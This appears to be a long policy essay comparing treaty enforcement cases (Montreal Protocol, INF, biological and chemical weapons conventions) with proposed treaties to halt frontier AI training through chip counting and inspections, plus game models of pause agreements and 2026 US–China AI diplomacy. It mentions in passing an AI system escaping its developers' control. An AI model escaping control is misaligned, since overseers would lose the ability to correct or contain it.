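| 10 | 8 | 0 |

Without the trade ban, a country would always save 2 by staying out of the treaty, as in a prisoner's dilemma. With the ban, a country prefers to join only once seven others have, as in an assurance game. If a fund pays the country's cost of 2, six others are enough. But if joining costs 12, a country stays out even when all ten others have joined, so a trade ban on these goods can't support a treaty that is too expensive.

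The protocol also had a way to reach the tipping point. It took effect only after at least 11 countries representing two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first members didn't risk being a small group with few trading partners. In 1990, members added a fund that paid poorer countries' costs, and richer countries had contributed $2.27 billion to it by July 2007.

India's decision to join the treaty suggests that both incentives mattered. It had planned to expand its production and use of CFCs, and at first it refused to join. It signed in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and members had promised payments, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. India's earlier plans are good evidence against the view that all members would have cut CFCs without the treaty.

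Barrett notes that members never had to impose the trade ban. Their threat to do so was credible because the ban would also have protected them. Without a ban, production could have moved to non-members, undercutting the members' companies and still damaging the ozone layer.

The companies that made CFCs had less reason to resist losing that market because the treaty opened another for substitutes, which they were the best placed to make. Ozone depletion was also an easier problem than most because it harmed every country, partly through deaths from skin cancer, and the chemicals were fairly cheap to replace.

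Some economists have argued that the protocol merely recorded cuts that countries would have made anyway out of self-interest. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. It is harder to tell how much each part contributed, since the trade threat, the fund and the substitutes all encouraged cuts. In a separate study of funding, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) found that offers of assistance substantially increase participation in environmental treaties. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, notes that treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste also limit trade with non-members, though the limits are designed quite differently.

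The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions, lacked these incentives. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30 percent above its target, and its government gave up on meeting the target. Members agreed in 2001 that a country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess, plus 30 percent, in the next period. But each country had to consent to its own next limit, so it could demand a generous one to cancel out the penalty. Members could also suspend a country's right to trade emission permits, but this would change the price of permits and hurt some of the countries imposing the suspension.

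Barrett concludes that a treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Negotiators can easily achieve one or two of these by giving up the rest. If penalties are tougher, for example, governments may accept only weak limits.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms treaties are rare partly because inspectors who can go anywhere to check compliance will also learn things that would help their own side win a war. They consider the usual explanation, that a state may be able to cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by allowing such inspections, and both sides would then save the cost of an arms race.

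Coe and Vaynman model one state that may arm secretly and another that watches it. In each period, a secret effort succeeds with probability *λ*. If it doesn't succeed, the other side detects it with probability *τ*. Leaving out their discount for future payoffs, the watched state can be trusted to comply if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *S* is the largest reward the other party can offer for compliance, *G* is what a cheater would gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying to build it. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the other party detects the effort or because the weapon is finished and everyone knows it exists. The right-hand side is the expected gain from trying.

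Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success per period, the deal holds when the chance of detection is at least about 33 percent. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the chance of detection has to be at least about 88 percent. The faster a state can build the weapon, the shorter the other side's response window, which is the time it has to detect and answer a breach before the breach becomes decisive.

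Inspections can also be too thorough. Suppose that inspections with more than a 60 percent chance of catching a cheat would reveal so much about the watched state's defences that the other side would rather attack than keep the deal. An agreement on the slower weapon is then possible if inspections have a 33 to 60 percent chance of catching a cheat, but no level of inspection works for the faster one.

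The naval treaties between the world wars needed no inspections, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could count them. The same great powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so only intrusive inspections would have convinced countries that others were complying. Britain refused such inspections because they would have exposed the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty described its small stocks of war material.

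Iraq is a more tragic example. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

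Coe and Vaynman claim that, without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. That seems too confident, since the United States also wanted Saddam gone. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that verification matters only once both sides are seriously open to a deal. But the trade-off has arisen in some very large arms races. The ones Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

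They suggest the trade-off would be milder if a trusted third party reported only whether a state was complying, or if better sensors let states monitor from outside. Limits are also easier to check when the restricted activity is large, slow and separate from other secrets. For example, inspectors can monitor the production of nuclear material at a few big plants more safely than they can search many military bases for signs that someone is turning it into bombs.

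### Inspecting missiles

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Both countries had spent years deploying these missiles, so the treaty did more than record what they already wanted to do.

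Earlier treaties had limited missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. INF missiles were smaller and travelled on mobile launchers, so each side needed inspectors on the ground. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

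The negotiators then narrowed what inspectors could see. The United States proposed access to only one missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders came to think inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it.

Besides the better design, the successful talks had a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 after the earlier talks failed. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, which summarises Vaynman's 2026 book, says that leadership changes and social unrest can open the way to arms control. We therefore can't tell from the INF talks whether the new inspections would have been enough without a new leader.

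The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew in August 2019, also complaining that China had never been bound by the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind it banned.

The INF Treaty had a commission for discussing disputes but no penalty short of ending the deal. When the United States withdrew, it also freed Russia from the limits. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the United States is generally reluctant to act on other countries' violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The five years between its accusation against Russia and its withdrawal fit this description. Still, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear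 Arms Control* credits the treaty, among other abandoned agreements, with stabilising the competition between East and West, and both sides did destroy the missiles.

### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* lists it among the binding treaties on biosecurity. It is legally binding, but it has no inspectors and no routine way to check compliance. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

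The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the real cause but couldn't prove it, and the government in Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. By then, Western governments had learned much more about the programme from scientists who had defected than from the treaty.

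The United States had given up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the convention. The treaty therefore formalised a decision the United States had already made, and it failed to restrain the Soviet Union.

Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet programme, because a Soviet government that wanted the weapons might have refused to sign a treaty that allowed them. Biology is also unusually hard to inspect. A small laboratory can produce a dangerous amount of a pathogen, and much of the equipment is also used to make vaccines. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that cooperation is hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread in both sectors, because inspectors then have to see a great deal that states want to protect.

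Members spent much of the 1990s negotiating inspections for the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger companies' trade secrets and American research on defences. Coe and Vaynman describe much the same trade-off, but in this case some of the secrets belonged to private firms.

### Inspecting private companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, solved more of this problem. It bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients are also used in ordinary products such as plastics, inks and pesticides, so the treaty had to cover private companies that had never made a weapon and did not intend to.

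It reaches them through their governments. Each member must pass laws that apply the ban to everyone on its territory. Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts report to a national authority, which sends declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW then selects plants and sends international inspectors, who check that the plant matches its declaration and isn't making banned chemicals. The lists and the rules depend on the danger:

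| Chemicals | Typical use | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1**, such as sarin | Weapons, with few peaceful uses | Tiny quantities for research, medicine and protection |
| **Schedule 2**, such as thiodiglycol | Weapons ingredients with limited commercial uses | Declarations, and inspections with at least 48 hours' notice |
| **Schedule 3**, such as phosgene | Large-scale industry | Declarations, and inspections with at least 120 hours' notice |

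Inspectors visit more than 200 industrial sites in a normal year. A visit doesn't imply suspicion, so a government can let inspectors in without seeming to admit wrongdoing. The rules also let companies protect confidential information that inspectors don't need.

Chemical companies helped to design this system and tried out inspections before the treaty was complete. As with the Montreal Protocol, trade limits also gave firms in a hesitant country a commercial reason to argue for joining. Members must restrict trade in some listed chemicals with non-members, and the American industry estimated that it could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, days before it took effect.

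Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they declared. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Some of this destruction would have happened without the treaty, since Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985.

The convention has been much weaker against governments that decide to cheat. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American military action after a sarin attack near Damascus. Investigators later found that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine after the country joined. In 2021, several years after those attacks, other members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of almost any site in another member state, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

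Of these cases, this treaty is the closest to binding AI labs through states, because it turns an international promise into a duty on private firms and lets outsiders check that they comply. But chemical companies had little to gain from making weapons, so a clean inspection record is weak evidence that inspections would stop a company from doing something very profitable.

### Conditions for success

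The cases support some conditions much better than others:

| What helps a treaty work | Evidence for it | Breadth of support |
|---|---|---|
| Others can detect a breach in time to respond | Battleships and INF missiles; biological weapons show the danger of its absence | Several cases |
| Inspections reveal little beyond compliance | The revised INF inspections; Iraq and interwar air forces failed on this point | Several cases |
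| Members can punish a breach without hurting themselves much | The steel tariffs and Montreal; Kyoto lacked it | Several cases, plus Hoffman and colleagues' statistics |
| Staying out is expensive | Montreal, and to a lesser extent chemical weapons | Mainly one case |
| Richer members pay poorer ones to join | Montreal | One case, plus Bernauer and colleagues' statistics |
| Regulated firms can profit from a substitute | Montreal | One case |
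| Governments pass the duty on to firms and admit outside inspectors | Chemical weapons | One case |

Detection and punishment have the broadest support as explanations for why treaties change behaviour, and a treaty seems to need both. The world learned of Syria's chemical attacks, but that did little to stop them. Violations are easiest to detect when the rule concerns large physical objects, which is also why some treaties require specific equipment, as they have for oil tankers.

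The conditions most directly about companies each rest on one case. None of the successful treaties covered here made private firms stop improving their main product when they had no replacement to sell. CFC makers had substitutes, and chemical companies could carry on with their ordinary business. Shipyards lost their battleship orders under the naval treaties, but governments were the only customers for battleships. Kyoto came closest to requiring this of an industry, since some countries had to burn less fossil fuel before cheap alternatives existed, and it had the weakest incentives of the treaties covered here.

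## What would a treaty on frontier AI need in order to hold?

Researchers have drafted treaties that would stop AI labs from building more capable models. The drafts rely mainly on inspectors counting chips, since training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. A treaty's survival would depend largely on whether inspectors can also find undeclared chips, and on how quickly a country that cheated could get ahead.

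### From a treaty to a lab

Suppose the United States and China agree to ban training runs above a certain size. Their treaty would bind AI companies only through domestic law. In the United States, the Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds majority, and Congress would probably have to pass a law making such runs illegal. An agency would then write rules, inspect data centres and punish violations. China would need laws and inspectors of its own.

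*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites two American precedents. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to companies, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol.

A government could sign the treaty and never pass a law to implement it, or pass the law and not enforce it. It could also run a secret project itself, which its own regulators would be unlikely to punish. Each country would therefore want to check the other's data centres directly.

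A treaty could bind a lab more firmly than a national law in one respect. A government can waive its own law, but if it has promised a rival to enforce that law, it risks losing the rival's restraint by granting a waiver. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an American lab would need written approval from both Chinese and American inspectors before starting any sizeable training run.

### The most detailed draft

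Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Their draft, from November 2025, would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, potentially decades. People could go on using existing models. The main limits concern the number of computing operations, or FLOP, that go into training:

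| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The lab reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs the inspectors' consent |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban could allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit compute instead. They deliberately set the threshold below the compute used to train leading models at the time, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

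The draft also gives countries 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would keep a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any of them. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction.

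The limits on chips and on training work together, because a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring is too slow to be much use for a banned run. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

If training methods kept improving, 16 H100s could train increasingly capable models in the same amount of time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, the 16 H100s could produce in a week a model as capable as one that had needed 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began.

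For this reason the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approve. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because a new algorithm takes up no space and uses no electricity until someone runs it on a large scale.

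Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. This would penalize staying out, as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then take further steps to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. They think a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else did.

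They don't expect governments to sign all this soon. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the limits in stages.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would stop development much later. According to Gan's (2026) summary in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 when AI matched the top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, labs could train models only in audited data centres, and research would be transparent.

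The drafts differ mainly on when to stop. Plan A would let people benefit from much more capable models and give governments six years to prepare for the pause. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as what they train next, which would be much more intrusive. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that governments may already have missed some of the opportunity to stop that early.

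### How inspectors would check

Verification would follow roughly the same steps under either plan:

1. Each government declares its large data centres and the chips inside them.
2. Inspectors count the chips and compare them with the register and with manufacturers' records. They follow new chips from the factory to a declared site.
3. Inspectors check what the chips are doing. They read a lab's training code before a run starts, and use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic while it continues. They can also repeat part of a declared run to see whether they get the same result.
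4. Intelligence agencies and inspectors search for sites that nobody declared.

New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and three firms make the special memory they need. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but Scher and colleagues note that it already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

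The third step would expose trade secrets, so the draft lets inspectors read code and data under supervision but not take any away. Chips could eventually report on their own use, which would reduce the need for visits.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. It divides verification into three tasks: making sure that monitored chips follow the rules, making sure that new chips enter monitored sites, and finding existing hidden chips. For each task it looks for an enforcement breaking point, the amount of compute below which a measure stops working. As models need less compute, a violation needs fewer chips, so a measure that works today can fail later.

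Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks would remain feasible. If inspectors couldn't tell what a monitored site was doing, they could cut its power, and if they couldn't track a factory's chips, they could halt production there. Finding hidden chips is the weakest point. Satellites can recognise a data centre with about 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, but smaller ones look increasingly ordinary. The last column of this table shows how soon each site could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues' ban begins, if its chips worked at full speed:

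| H100s at the site | What someone could see from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's | 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

Real training runs usually take two or three times as long, but a site that satellites would probably miss could still break the ban in about a month. Scher and colleagues' draft would therefore depend heavily on informants, sales records and intelligence agencies.

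A higher limit would be much easier to enforce. Two of the other proposals ban only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to complete such a run. But a higher limit would also let labs legally train far more capable models, so negotiators would have to choose between a limit low enough to be safe and one high enough to enforce.

The figure of 10,000 chips is uncertain because it comes from a single test. A program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts of power and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the data centres in the test had not been concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

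Ownership records reduce the number of chips that inspectors would have to search for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for 100 sites of 10,000 chips each. But if inspectors tracked all new chips, they would have to find the hidden chips only once, and the hidden chips would become outdated.

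### How long could a pause last?

Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine what happens after someone detects a violation. Gan does, in a game between two countries that agree to pause the development of more capable AI while they continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. Each country can keep the agreement or secretly break it, and without inspections it receives these payoffs:

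| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan calculates these numbers from assumptions about what countries want. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of the technology is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one of them gets ahead while the other waits. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs are therefore:

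- both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- a country advances alone: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- both advance: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- a country pauses while its rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both countries advance and get 1.0.

Now suppose the countries pay for monitoring. Let the monitoring intensity *m* be the average number of times per month that it would detect an ongoing violation, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance of detecting a violation in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Otherwise, the cheating country gets 3.2.

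Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 minus 2.2 times the chance of detection. For this to be no more than the 2.5 from complying, the chance of detection must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. This gives a lower limit on monitoring:

*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

There is also an upper limit, because neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. Both get 2.5 by pausing and 1.0 by racing, so each gains 1.5. Gan sets the price of monitoring at 27*m*, which means that

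*m* ≤ 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056.

Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.9 months. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, because the follower would need that long to catch up with the paused leader. The follower is only six months behind, but in Gan's example learning from the leader accounts for 81 percent of its initial progress, and that progress slows as the gap closes and there is less left to learn.

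The window then shrinks, even if both countries comply. They keep adding compute, which in the model doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later will advance faster. This table shows what happens:

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
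| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but they would cost so much that both countries would rather race.

Cheaper monitoring would help a great deal. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could continue through month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. Gan's calculation stops there because a country that cheated later could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause.

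If a country takes two months to restart after it detects a violation, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If the countries also promise to do equal amounts of safety research, and inspectors verify it, pausing becomes safer and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The window shrinks in this model only because compute keeps growing, so a treaty that also limited chip production could probably last longer. Plan A's five-year pause would need a measure like this.

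An agreement is harder between countries that are more alike. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind and had to rely on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months. The countries would then need about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the start. They would pay for it at half of Gan's usual price, but not at the full price.

### What the game leaves out

The dates depend on the payoffs and the price of monitoring, which Gan chose as illustrations. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the agreement fails at first because, if one country cheated, the other would rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so monitoring could not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research,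 a race would be survivable enough to make the threat credible. Cooperation would then be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The game also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. So cheating is only as tempting as the game assumes if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack or threats.

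The model includes the money and staff that monitoring requires but not the harm that inspections could do to a country's security. An inspector who learns where a rival keeps its chips also learns what to bomb or hack. Coe and Vaynman consider this trade-off between monitoring and security the main obstacle to arms control. If the harm to each country equaled what it spends on monitoring, the total burden would double, and the agreement in Gan's example couldn't begin. The model also assumes that inspectors never report a violation that didn't happen.

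Even with enough monitoring, each country would still do best to race if it expected the other to race, as in an assurance game. Each would therefore also need some reason to believe that the other intended to pause.

A treaty can deter violations without reliably preventing them. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. Reducing a cheating country's chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take a monitoring intensity of about 0.19, more than three times the most that either country would pay for. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, governments should value an agreement much more than they do in Gan's example, but if not, a treaty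 that only deters cheating might be good enough.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington. According to a White House statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report published after the summit, says the White House had not specified when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

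A channel like this could be valuable if an AI system escaped its developers' control or if one country mistook an accident for an attack. But it relies on each country to report its own problems. A government secretly breaking a treaty would have no reason to report itself, so the channel adds little to Gan's *m*.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to "open it up" to China, because America was leading by at least a year.

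US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common tests would help a future treaty, since inspectors can't easily enforce a limit on capabilities that the two countries measure differently.

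After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports his account alongside a more general one from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which said Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions inspections or a limit on training. An agreement on military decisions could make war less likely, but it wouldn't stop a lab from dropping a safeguard on a commercial model.

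At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in the same city, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anyone "control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has been much more open to international rules. In 2025 he promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which could set rules and make AI a "public good", as Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports. But he has mostly called for wider access to AI and shared governance, and he hasn't promised to slow China's labs either.

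The two countries also continue to compete over chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

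### Other diplomacy

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States helped negotiate it, but China did not. It covers public authorities and companies that act for them, and lets each member decide how to address risks from other companies. It exempts national security and most research on systems that are not yet in use. A country could therefore follow it fully without limiting how a lab trains its next model.

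The British prime minister has called for a global pact on AI. Britain could host negotiations or persuade its allies to join, but a pact on frontier models would have little effect without the United States and China, where companies develop most of them.

### Is a treaty out of reach?

The political case against a treaty is that Trump believes the United States is ahead and sees no reason to stop. One reply is that a joint pause would preserve America's lead over China, whereas an American pause alone would let China catch up. This is only partly reassuring, because a lead is worth less if neither country may advance further. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would give up America's technological lead.

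A larger American lead would give the United States more time to respond to Chinese cheating, but it might also make China less willing to freeze a losing position. In Gan's game, if the leader expects to end a race with 60 percent of control instead of half, the agreement lasts only until month 2.9, because the follower gains less from pausing. Export controls have a similar drawback. If they slowed the follower's own research by 25 percent, its catch-up time would rise from 12 to 13.5 months, but they are also among the main disputes between the two governments.

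Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, dispute the idea that the country ahead in AI should want a race. They argue that the United States could lose, that a country afraid of being permanently overtaken might start a war, and that the winner might lose control of the AI it had built. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet, and warn that the United States could provoke it to start by racing. If they are right about China, it might give up little by signing a treaty, but its compliance would then be weak evidence that the treaty had changed its behavior.

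Some doubt that verification could ever be good enough. Rendall and colleagues themselves point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Counting chips avoids part of this problem, but only while dangerous models need a lot of chips. If someone found a way to build superintelligence with a few hundred, satellites and a register of large data centres would be little help. Scher and colleagues accept that a new approach to AI could defeat their agreement, which is one reason they would restrict research.

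The time needed to negotiate a treaty may be an even bigger problem. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a lab could match a model's capability nine years later with about one twenty-thousandth of the compute. An initially strict limit would be almost meaningless by the time the treaty was signed. The draft lets its technical body change the limits immediately for up to 30 days, but only once the treaty exists.

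Others worry that the treaty itself would be dangerous, because a government that monitors large data centres and keeps track of AI researchers could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave the most powerful technology in history in the hands of one to ten people. This reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly near. Someone who thinks it is many decades away would see the treaty as bringing surveillance now in exchange for protection that nobody needs yet.

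Supporters of a treaty mostly agree that governments would not sign one today. They expect this to change if leaders come to believe that the risk of extinction is even 10 percent, and Scher and colleagues want a draft ready when that happens. It is hard to say how likely that is. The INF Treaty also looked unlikely until the Soviet Union had a new leader.

Before then, the United States and China could, for example, exchange lists of their data centres above 10 megawatts. Each can already check the other's sites by satellite, without sending inspectors. The exchange wouldn't limit what any lab does, but it would tell each side's intelligence agencies little they don't already know, and it would start a count of the chips before there are many more to find.

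## When has forced disclosure changed what companies do?

Even without a treaty, a government can make companies in its territory publish information. Disclosure usually deters a company only if someone reacts to the information. Researchers have looked for such reactions among diners, workers, investors and heart patients, with mixed results. The closest precedent for AI labs is an American rule that makes listed companies reveal when they loosen their codes of ethics, and it has mostly failed.

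### From publication to reaction

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. They say that for disclosure to work, the information must reach someone who can act on it, and that person must act, for example by shopping elsewhere. The company must then notice the reaction and fix the problem.

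Most disclosures can fail to change what a company does even when each step between disclosure and improvement is fairly likely. Suppose that 60 percent of disclosures reach someone who could act, that half of those people act, and that the company makes an improvement in half of those cases. Then only 15 percent of disclosures lead to an improvement. Even if every disclosure reached someone who could act, the figure would rise only to 25 percent.

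Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) compared eight major policies in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* and concluded that disclosure works when the information becomes part of the everyday routines of both the people who use it and the companies that provide it. People choosing a restaurant already look at the window, so a hygiene grade posted there takes almost no effort to use, whereas few of them would look up an inspection report.

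### Factories and restaurants

The best-known American example is the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each year, large factories have to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. The law set no limit on the releases. When the first reports came out in 1989, the share prices of companies in the inventory fell, and over the next decade factories reported much smaller releases.

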